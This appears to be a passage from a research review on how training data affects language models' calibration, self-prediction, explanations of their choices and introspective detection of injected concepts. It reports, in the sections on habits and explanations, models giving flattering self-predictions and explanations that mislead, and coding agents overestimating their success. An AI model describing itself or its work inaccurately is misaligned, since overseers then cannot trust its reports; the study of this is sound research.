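This value depends smoothly on the model's parameters, so training can adjust it directly before the model samples a better number. Before training, the model's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.472 on seven math tests and 0.418 on four coding tests.

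| Method | Math tests, trained on math | Math tests, trained on code | Code tests, trained on code | Code tests, trained on math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.199 | 0.335 | 0.182 | 0.315 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.075 | 0.228 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.153 | 0.330 |
| CREDO | 0.103 | 0.117 | 0.064 | 0.138 |

For the three methods that train confidence, training on code calibrated models on math about as well as training on math did. But training on math left calibration error on code two to three times as high as training on code did.

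That looks like evidence that code teaches calibration better than math does. The results for individual tests point to another explanation. Here are four of them for the RLCR model trained on math:

| Test | Subject | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (held-out problems) | Math | 82% | 0.054 |
| HumanEval+ | Code | 86% | 0.054 |
| AIME 2025 | Math | 38% | 0.345 |
| DeepCoder | Code | 39% | 0.311 |

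The model was well calibrated on easy problems and badly calibrated on hard ones, and the subject made almost no difference. The RLCR model trained on code was also about equally well calibrated on easy code and math problems. It got 87% right on both the code set HumanEval+ and the math set MATH-500, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.111 on HumanEval+ and 0.102 on MATH-500.

The math training set was easier than the coding set. After training, the RLCR models solved 82% of held-out problems from the math set and 45% of those from the coding set. A model that is usually right during training learns that high confidence is usually rewarded, and it will be overconfident on harder problems. Three of the four coding tests were hard for the math-trained model, so its average ECE on code was high. Much of the apparent effect of domain may therefore come from the difficulty of the training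 problems. Training on math problems as hard for the model as the coding problems would test this.

The AUROC results fit this account, since lowering every confidence by the same amount doesn't change AUROC. On the math tests, the RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.831 after training on math and 0.815 after training on code. On the coding tests, it had 0.815 after training on code and 0.792 after training on math. Training on code instead of math lowered CREDO's AUROC on the math tests more, from 0.933 to 0.855, but it was still higher than the other methods' AUROC.

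Training with ordinary GRPO on the other subject lowered ECE here but raised it in the earlier studies by Damani and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues. Part of the reason is probably that GRPO on code raised the model's math accuracy from 44% to 56%, which by itself lowers the ECE of an overconfident model.

### Monitors that lose their value outside math

Some confidence measures work well in one domain but are barely better than chance in another. Damani and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to read the ordinary RLVR model's math solutions and predict whether they were right. Its AUROC was 0.78 on math and 0.55 on the non-math datasets, where chance is 0.5. The AUROC of a linear probe, which predicts correctness from a weighted sum of the model's activations, dropped from 0.65 to 0.53.

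The best RLCR variant on math, which first had a short round of SFT, also reached an AUROC of 0.78 there, but it kept 0.66 outside math. Two monitors that were equally good at spotting wrong math answers thus differed considerably in how well they spotted wrong answers elsewhere. The RLCR variant transferred better, but its accuracy outside math fell from the starting model's 47.8% to 43.8%.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transferred better than the classifiers. The model could reason about its uncertainty, it could use the same internal representations to answer and to judge the answer, and its confidence had to keep adjusting as it got better at solving problems during training.

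*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the last of these. Its method, CoCal, trains a small companion network to predict correctness from the main model's activations. The companion learns from answers the main model gave throughout its RLVR training on math, including early on, when it made many mistakes. CoCal did better on math than a network with the same structure that learned only from the finished model's answers. Ni and colleagues report that its lead over that network, and over RLCR and DCPO, widened on factual questions. This doesn't show that CoCal was well calibrated on facts, because the alternatives may have gotten worse faster. The companion's ability to predict correctness from activations is also separate from the main model's stated confidence, which CoCal leaves unchanged.

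*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reports a narrower kind of transfer, between datasets within the same domain. Kale trained predictors on open models' activations from before the answer to match the estimates of a probe that had access to activations from after it. The nine datasets covered factual recall, logic and math, with three for each.

Kale's probes also suggest that the models' stated confidence leaves out information contained in their activations, especially on facts and logic. Probes on activations from before the answer had an ECE 0.18 lower than stated confidence on facts and 0.20 lower on logic, but only 0.01 lower on math. The gain in AUROC was also smallest on math. Before a model has worked through a math problem, its activations may contain less information about whether it will succeed.

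### What a trained confidence follows

None of these experiments shows what the models learned to report. Yax and colleagues investigated that question with ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model to predict, before answering and without any written reasoning, its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions, measured as the probability it assigned to the right option. The retrained copy could no longer answer questions, so it was in effect predicting the original model's performance.

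The researchers built five datasets from three collections of questions. MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, and a set of arithmetic problems each came in four-option and ten-option versions. The fifth dataset was MedMCQA, which has four-option medical questions. For testing, they held out whole categories, such as philosophy from MMLU-Pro and ophthalmology from MedMCQA. They repeated every training run five times and tested each trained model on all five datasets.

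The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on held-out categories from the dataset a model had trained on. But confidence can correlate with accuracy while actually reflecting something else. Output consistency is the obvious candidate, because a capable model's consistent answers are usually right.

To separate the effects of accuracy and consistency, Yax and colleagues correlated the model's confidence with each. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When the model reliably chose the same wrong option, it predicted an accuracy far above the true one, which was close to zero. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, although its true accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

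On arithmetic, the result was reversed, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Testing every model on every dataset shows when this reversal happens. The last column subtracts the correlation with consistency from the correlation with accuracy, so a positive number means confidence follows accuracy more closely.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average difference |
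|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic, either version | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Neither training on math nor answering math questions was enough on its own for a model to recognize its errors, though the first row might suggest that math training teaches this. In the other two rows, models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency on other subjects, and models trained on other subjects also followed consistency on arithmetic.

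The test questions resembled the training questions more closely in the first row than in the others. The held-out arithmetic category was multiplication by a one-digit number, as in 48,213 × 7. The training data included multiplication by two-digit and three-digit numbers, and addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers. A model that has learned how often it succeeds at those can make a good guess about its accuracy on the held-out category, whereas knowing how often it succeeds at surgery questions helps it much less in predicting its accuracy on ophthalmology questions.

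Two further results support this explanation. After Yax and colleagues trained models on medical questions for eight passes through the data, confidence on the training questions followed accuracy almost perfectly, so accuracy tracking isn't limited to arithmetic. Confidence on held-out topics still followed consistency. The researchers also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning from the nearest training questions. For more distant questions, confidence was closer to consistency and further from accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only about a quarter of the variation, but the direction was the same for every training dataset.

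Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training than accuracy tracking. A model's final layers encode its answer probabilities almost directly, so a confidence predictor there might simply copy them. To check, the researchers moved the predictor to the middle of the network and retrained it. Its average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, mostly because it got worse at tracking accuracy on arithmetic. Confidence followed consistency as closely as before, so consistency tracking doesn't seem to depend on the final layers.

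Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge and accuracy tracking to what an outside observer learns from a model's record. The comparison for accuracy is apt, because a teacher who had marked a thousand of the model's multiplications could predict whether it would get the next one right without looking inside it. The comparison for consistency is weaker, since an observer could also measure consistency by asking the same question many times.

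### Can output consistency explain the transfer results?

If a model learns on math to report how stable its answer is, it can do the same on trivia, because some of its answers are more stable than others in every subject. Its confidence would separate right from wrong answers to some extent wherever right answers are more stable, but it would still be too high on questions where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. This matches the main pattern in the transfer studies, where AUROC outside the training subject usually improves but calibration error on SimpleQA stays large. It would also explain why the separate classifier in Damani and colleagues' experiments did so badly outside math, since its input was a single finished solution, without the other answers the model might have given.

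The linear probe is harder to explain this way, because it had access to the model's activations. A likely reason is that it read them too late. Damani and colleagues point out that a reasoning model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so when it writes the answer, it gives that answer a high probability whether or not it's correct. The probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of only 0.52 on math. If consistency explains why RLCR transfers, it has to be consistency between separate attempts at the problem, which Yax and colleagues did not measure.

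Damani and colleagues came close to testing this. They sampled many answers to the same question, averaged the model's stated confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. The model trained on HotpotQA had totals close to 1 on HotpotQA, but often higher on other datasets. If stated confidence were the share of attempts that reach an answer, the total would always be 1, so the model was not reporting that share on those other datasets.

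The excess doesn't rule out Yax and colleagues' version of consistency, which gives one value per question. Suppose a model splits its probability 90% to 10% between two of four options. Its consistency is about 0.77 whichever option it picks, so the values for the two answers add up to about 1.53. The totals are compatible with a model whose confidence reflects how settled it is on a question, but not whether it has just given its less likely answer.

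*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* found that training a model to state its confidence in a single answer didn't help it compare its confidence on two questions, or vice versa. If training had taught the model a general sense of how settled its answers are, it should have improved at both tasks. Perhaps the model already has this sense before training, and training teaches the model to use it in one kind of report.

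Fan and colleagues have evidence that some of the signal is there from the start. Before any calibration training, they computed an average from the probabilities that Qwen3-8B gave to each digit of its confidence, instead of using the number it wrote. This raised AUROC from 0.644 to 0.765 on math and from 0.690 to 0.782 on code. If calibration training mainly improves how a model reports a signal it already has, a change of subject should do less harm than a change in the kind of report. The results so far fit that prediction, but they come from different models and training methods.

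Output consistency is therefore a good explanation for the models that answered directly and a plausible one for those that reasoned. Difficulty explains a separate part of the results, since a model's general level of confidence seems to reflect how often it was right during training. Researchers could test the consistency explanation for reasoning models by sampling repeated solutions to questions outside the training domain and checking whether stated confidence follows agreement among the solutions or accuracy when the two differ.

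### Errors that look like knowledge

If the explanation is right, calibration training on one subject will help least with the errors that matter most in another. For example, a model given calibration training on math might answer 100 medical questions several times each. It always gets 60 right, and it repeats the same wrong answer on each of another 20. On the last 20 its answers vary, and it gets 5 right. If its confidence follows consistency, it might state 0.95 for the 80 questions it answers consistently, including the 20 it gets wrong, and 0.3 for the rest.

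This model's ECE is 0.17 and its AUROC is 0.68, close to the 0.21 and 0.68 that RLCR reached outside HotpotQA. A doctor who checks only the low-confidence answers will find 15 errors and miss the 20 to which the model assigned a confidence of 0.95. Average scores like these can look like successful transfer even when the model is nearly certain of more than half of its wrong answers.

Accuracy tracking could lower the model's confidence in those 20 answers, but in Yax and colleagues' experiments it extended only to questions close to the training data. A model would therefore need calibration data that included similar medical questions, and more math data wouldn't help, even if the model became well calibrated on math.

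Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors, because a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. Their experiments don't establish a limit that strong, since the models were small, had to answer without reasoning, and ran at reduced numerical precision. A model that reasons through a question may find a contradiction that makes it less confident in a wrong belief. But reasoning made wrong answers agree more often in Althoubi's experiments, so it may also make some errors harder to detect.

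## Does training data change how well a model predicts its own behavior?

Yax and colleagues trained models to forecast their own accuracy, but an observer with a record of a model's past answers could often have made the same forecast. Researchers studying self-prediction test this directly by giving an outside model the same record and checking which of the two models predicts better.

A model may predict its answer ("Will the number you give be even?") or whether it will succeed ("Will your code pass the tests?"). It may also explain a choice by naming what in the input led to it. Such an explanation implies a prediction that changing the named feature would change the choice. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

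### The test for privileged access

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed a test for privileged access that later studies have adopted. A model has privileged access if it has an advantage over an outsider with the same evidence. They recorded a model's answers to many prompts, then trained the model on hypothetical questions about those answers. For example, one prompt asks for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. If the model answered "Togo", it was trained to reply "o" when asked what the second character of its response would be. Other questions asked whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

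An outside model then had the same training on the first model's answers. Training used 30,000 examples from six datasets, and these are the accuracies on six other datasets:

| Model to predict | Its own predictions, before training | Its own predictions, after training | Outside model's predictions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

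Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. After training, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted itself better than the other could. Because the advantage held in both directions, GPT-4o's greater general ability can't explain it. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o stopped getting better at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

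The training data showed only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained models learned something about their less likely answers. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter of its answer should be "a" 70% of the time. On a task like this, training Llama on its own answers cut the average deviation between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. When one model predicted another, the deviation fell only to 21.3.

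Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. The training also did not consistently improve results on tests of self-knowledge less similar to the training task, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate with each other.

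### Do predictions keep up with new training data?

Post-training on any subject changes a model's behavior, so a model that could predict its own behavior beforehand might keep predicting the old behavior afterward. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. On prompts where the model's behavior had changed, 35.4% of its predictions matched the new behavior, 21.7% matched the old, and the other 43% matched neither.

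Ordinary training examples can therefore change both a model's behavior and its predictions of that behavior, though the predictions matched the behavior only loosely. Math or dialogue data could plausibly have the same effect.

*Me, Myself, and π* reports a similar experiment without training in self-prediction. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions from Dolly, a collection of general instructions, to begin its responses with arbitrary words from a list of 50. Some training targets set the first word and others set the second. They then asked the model, "What will my first word likely be?" The fine-tuning data included no such questions, but the model learned to give the right word.

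The paper presents this as an explanation of how models come to predict themselves without being taught to. A simpler explanation is that the model associates a question with a word. If it has learned to write "lamp" after a question about volcanoes, it may write "lamp" whenever that question is in the prompt, whatever else the prompt asks. The researchers also restricted the model's output to the 50 words, which ruled out most other replies. A useful control would keep the volcano question but ask for the first word that a different model would write. If the reply is still "lamp", the model is relying on the association rather than predicting its own behavior.

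Either way, the forecast accurately predicts the model's behavior, so it counts as self-knowledge in the behavioral sense. But an outside model trained on the same 500 pairs could presumably make the same forecast, so the experiment is not evidence of privileged access.

### Single answers and general habits

Developers care more about habits, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, than about the second letter of an answer. *Strangers to Themselves* asked models to predict such rates across nine evaluations. When models saw only a description of each situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their measured behavior. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behavior, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves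 reached 0.35. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. Models predicted harmful behavior about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for a generic agent.

The researchers then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the behavior in those records, but the training also changed that behavior. For example, a model that gives in to objections 30% of the time could learn to report that rate. If the training also raises the rate to 45%, the report is accurate only for the model before training. The gains were also narrow, since training on overall rates didn't help models predict from individual test questions, nor did training on individual prompts help them predict overall rates.

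The paper's explanation also fits the results from *Looking Inward*. A model computes its answer to a prompt while it processes that prompt, so training can teach it to base a report on that computation. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in any single computation, so a model can only learn it as a fact, the way an outsider would. If this is right, a model's learned reports about its habits will go out of date more easily after new post-training than its predictions of single answers.

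### Training models to explain their choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied explanations by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, and drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character. The character picks the option with the higher score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

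Here x is an option's normalized value on an attribute and w is that attribute's weight. Suppose Macbeth is choosing a condo and gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and natural light a weight of −40. With the other attributes equal, a condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 52, and one with 0.6 and 0.1 scores 44, so Macbeth takes the first.

The training data for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini included 50 choices per character but not the attribute weights behind those choices. When asked how heavily they were weighing each attribute, the trained models gave numbers that correlated with the weights behind their actual choices. Answers from versions without this training showed little or no correlation with those weights (0.10 and −0.01).

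Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested 100 new characters with new kinds of choices, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. For these, the models relied on preferences they already had. Each cell gives the correlation between reported and actual weights before and after training on correct reports:

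| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, other characters | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, new kinds of choices | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

So training on self-reports about one set of subjects can improve self-reports about others. But every task had two options and five attributes, and the researchers didn't test reports about any other kind of process. Common sense may also help in the bottom row, because most people could guess roughly what matters in a cereal. The experiment included no outside model trained on the same reports, which would have shown how much of the improvement required access to the model itself. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect.

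### Can an outsider explain the choice as well?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared models' explanations of themselves with explanations by outsiders. In one of their tasks, a model judges from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A separate predictor model then guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

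$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Mayne and colleagues measured gain as the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 86% is a 30% gain. Across 18 models and seven datasets, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Gains fell in all five model families, including by 1.7 points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 points for GPT-5.

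They interpret this as evidence of privileged access, and it may be, but outsiders' explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. The outsiders had never studied the model they replaced, so some of the remaining difference could come from habits that an outsider could learn from a record of the model's behavior.

Explanations can also mislead. In a traffic dilemma where going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women, GPT-5.2 went straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. Results from Olmo 3 checkpoints suggest that explanations may become more informative during post-training, which would be an effect of training stage and not necessarily of domain.

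In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave the outsider the same training as the model itself. They started from odd behavior in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the parameters a and b. Each edit yields a yes-or-no question for the model about whether the change would have altered its behavior.

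Training Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 such questions also improved its predictions about itself in a setting outside its training. When users added their opinion to a story about a personal dispute, the untrained model always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted this in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of cases where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved less. It identified none of the cases where the opinion mattered before training and 11% after.

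Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about themselves and, separately, on the same number about each other. They found no privileged access, meaning that neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it. Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the trained models on new questions of the same kind by reading the transcripts.

The evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier work by Belinda Li and colleagues did find privileged access with the same two models, in a narrower test about hints planted in prompts. Karvonen's group suggests that a model may first need to learn its general habits from the data, and that the group's more varied questions would require more data before any private signal could appear. The type of question may also matter. A model can give the second letter of its answer using only the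 answer it is already computing, but to say what an edit to the prompt would change, it has to compare two prompts, one of which it never processed.

In an additional experiment, Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities on ordinary chat close to the original model's. The model still learned to answer the questions, and its other behavior barely changed. The penalty didn't make the model's predictions more accurate, but by limiting changes in behavior, it could keep them from going out of date during training.

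### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

Researchers can easily violate the privileged access condition by accident. In one study that Singh and colleagues re-examined, models read sentences about ethical and unethical acts and learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words matched or beat the models, so the task did not require access to their internal states. When the researchers derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy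 dropped almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

Second-order computation is much harder to establish. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passed a threshold would give reliable reports without representing its own state as a state. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' result meets the privileged-access condition, but a model that simulates its own answer doesn't need a representation of itself. They also grant that Plunkett and colleagues' preference experiments have strong controls against guessing from the input, but the reports could still come from stored facts about the preferences, which the model learned along with the choices.

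*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) also requires introspection to be more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. Strictly applied, this requirement would seem to exclude even the *Looking Inward* result, because anyone who can run the model could have it answer the prompt and check the second letter of its answer.

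Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models whether their sampling temperature was high or low. Whatever the actual setting, the models almost always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence on request and a low one after writing a factual sentence. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it. But temperature is an unusually hard case because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so a model's failure to report it is little evidence about whether the model can report states inside the network.

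For a developer who only wants accurate forecasts, privileged access matters more than second-order computation, because privileged access determines whether asking the model adds anything to studying its past behavior. Accuracy scores can't show second-order computation, so if a new data mixture makes a model better at predicting itself, that alone won't tell us whether the model has begun to introspect in this stronger sense.

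### Predicting success on coding tasks

A coding agent that can predict when it will fail can hand the task to someone else. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved with capability.

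In another experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row. It earned a dollar for solving a task, lost a dollar for failing and could decline. The researchers chose the tasks so that it could solve half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. After seeing some of its own failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut back to accepting about half of the offers and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more cautious and turned down more of the offers it already considered risky, but it was no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

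This resembles some of the calibration results, where training lowered a model's confidence without improving its ability to spot its errors. Here the model learned from examples in the prompt rather than from training, so this result doesn't show how a training data mixture would affect the model.

Working through a task doesn't reliably help a model predict its own success either. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 multi-step software problems, and asked for an updated estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found that coding agents overestimated their success, both before and after doing the work. Their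 actual success rates were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models predicted their own success on SWE-bench no better than other models did. Developers train reasoning models heavily on problems with checkable answers, so these models should have had an advantage if practice with code teaches models what they can do. The result is only weak evidence against an effect of code data, because reasoning models differ from the others in much more than how much code they trained on. Rewarding models for passing tests also doesn't require them to predict whether they will pass, so they may not have practiced that skill.

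### The missing comparison of math, code and dialogue

None of these studies compares a model's self-prediction after training on math, on code and on dialogue, so it is still unknown whether the domain matters. The methods to find out already exist.

Researchers could start with a model that has learned to predict its own answers, as GPT-4o did in *Looking Inward*. They would fine-tune one copy on math, one on code and one on dialogue, with the same objective, number of examples and response length. None of this data would mention the model. They would then ask each copy to predict its answers to new prompts, from the three domains and from unrelated subjects, and check whether the predictions match the copy's new behavior, the original model's behavior or neither.

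To test for privileged access, researchers would next train each copy and an outside model on the same record of that copy's new answers. The outside model should come from a different family, because the three copies share most of their weights and one could probably simulate another.

Two side effects of training could look like a change in self-knowledge. Training on math might make a model's answers more uniform and so easier for anyone to predict. Binder and colleagues handled this by choosing prompts on which behavior was about equally varied before and after training. The math-trained copy might also start every response with a line of working, which would make questions about its first word trivial. Requiring a short final answer and asking about that instead would avoid this problem.

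If the math copy lost more of its advantage over the outside model than the dialogue copy did, even on unrelated subjects, the domain would be the likely cause. If all three copies lost about the same amount, the cause would more likely be further training of any kind. The researchers could also ask each copy to estimate its chance of success before every math and coding problem. This would show whether training in one domain helps a model predict its own success there, and whether that improvement carries over to the other domain.

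## Which training data let a model report its internal states?

Researchers have compared how different training domains affect a model's reports of its internal states, but this kind of comparison is still missing for self-prediction. They trained copies of one model with the same method, each on a different domain, and tested whether each copy could detect when someone had altered its activations. Detection varied somewhat with the domain, but much more with the training method.

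### How concept injection works

Asking a model what it is thinking about proves little, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts and it can imitate them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced concept injection to get around this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. With "bread" as the concept, it works like this:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
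2. The researcher does the same for many other words and subtracts their average. The result is a vector that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that some trials will include an injected thought and others won't.
4. On injection trials, the researcher adds the vector at the chosen layer while the model reads the question and replies. On control trials, the researcher adds nothing.
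5. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Another language model grades the reply.

In step 4, the activations h become

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. A weak injection usually has no effect on the answer, and a strong one takes over the reply. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, one model claimed that there was a faint speck of dust.

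Graders score detection and identification separately because correct identification is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. If a researcher starts the model's reply with "Yes, the thought is about", the model may finish it correctly without noticing anything. For detection, the model has to answer "yes" or "no" based on whether its activations are unusual, and the "bread" vector has no obvious connection to the word "yes".

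### Why false positives matter

A detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate, the share of control trials in which the model claims to detect something. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. It claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of control trials, so its answers did not depend on whether a thought had been injected.

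Their main score is therefore the detection rate minus the false positive rate. A model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" scores 0.

An injection might make the model answer "yes" to any question. This would raise the detection rate but not the false positive rate in control trials, so subtracting false positives wouldn't correct for it. Researchers check for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is clearly "no".

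### What Lindsey found in Claude models

Lindsey tested nine Claude models from 2024 and 2025. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before using the word for that concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded most often, on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the nine models had a false positive in 100 control trials, and in Opus 4.1 the injections didn't produce extra "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

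In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", a model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The injection had changed what the model wrote without leading it to report anything. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

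Lindsey also tested whether a model uses its earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually answered that it had not. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to answer that the word was intentional and give a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the difference had to come from the activations.

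Two comparisons suggest that post-training affects a model's ability to report its internal states. The base models Lindsey tested had fairly high false positive rates and no net success. Among the Claude versions post-trained to minimize refusals, some raised many false alarms, and some of the older ones detected injections better than their production counterparts. But these versions differed in their whole post-training, so the results can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

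### Preference training in Olmo

Macar and colleagues traced the ability to DPO by testing Olmo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. The base and SFT checkpoints often gave false positives in control trials, where no thought was injected, and could not distinguish these from injection trials. After DPO, false positives fell to about zero, and the model still detected some injections.

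To separate the method from the data, the researchers also ran their own training from the SFT checkpoint. They drew 5,000 preference pairs at random from Olmo's data, a small part of a dataset whose size Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* gives as about 260,000 pairs. Then they varied how the model learned from those pairs, updating only a small set of added weights each time:

| Training from the SFT checkpoint | Detection minus false positives (points) | Injection trials with detection and the right concept |
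|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO with each pair's labels assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with all labels reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on the rejected responses | −16.2 | 4.6% |

DPO and SFT on the preferred responses started from the same model and used the same 5,000 good answers, yet they ended 28 points apart. Training on good answers alone wasn't enough. The model also needed worse answers for comparison, and the training had to consistently favor the better answer in each pair. A different contrastive loss also worked, so the result didn't depend on the exact DPO formula.

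A negative score means that the model claimed to detect a thought more often when there was none than when one had been injected. The grading may explain part of this, because injections make replies less coherent and incoherent replies count as failures to detect. A model can climb from −11.5 to 0 just by learning to answer "no" every time. Only the part of a score above 0 is evidence that a model can tell injections from controls, and the score for random labels (+0.6) is too close to 0 to show that ability.

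The share of trials in which a model names the right concept can overstate its ability to detect an injected vector. SFT on the preferred responses raised this share to 4.6%, although the resulting model couldn't tell trials with a vector from trials without one at all. If a model often answers "yes", it will sometimes name "bread" correctly because the vector pushes it toward that word.

The result is also sensitive to β in the DPO loss. The score was +5.8 with β at 0.01, +14.4 at 0.1 and −0.3 at 0.5. In Gemma 3 27B, DPO on the base model raised the score from −2.7 to +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's own instruction-tuned version. Google's post-training must include something important that this short run of preference training lacked.

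### One domain at a time

Macar and colleagues then repeated the DPO run with pairs from one domain only, and again with every domain except one. They inferred each pair's domain from a label in the dataset. The ± figures are theirs:

| Domain | Only this domain: detection minus false positives | Only this domain: right concept | Every other domain: detection minus false positives | Every other domain: right concept |
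|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | +14.9 ± 1.8 | 6.0% | +8.3 ± 2.3 | 5.4% |
| General | +11.9 ± 2.3 | 6.4% | +13.1 ± 2.2 | 5.4% |
| Instruction following | +10.5 ± 2.3 | 6.8% | +11.6 ± 2.2 | 5.8% |
| Science | +8.7 ± 2.3 | 5.4% | +11.9 ± 2.3 | 5.8% |
| Code | +8.3 ± 2.2 | 3.4% | +14.2 ± 2.3 | 6.8% |
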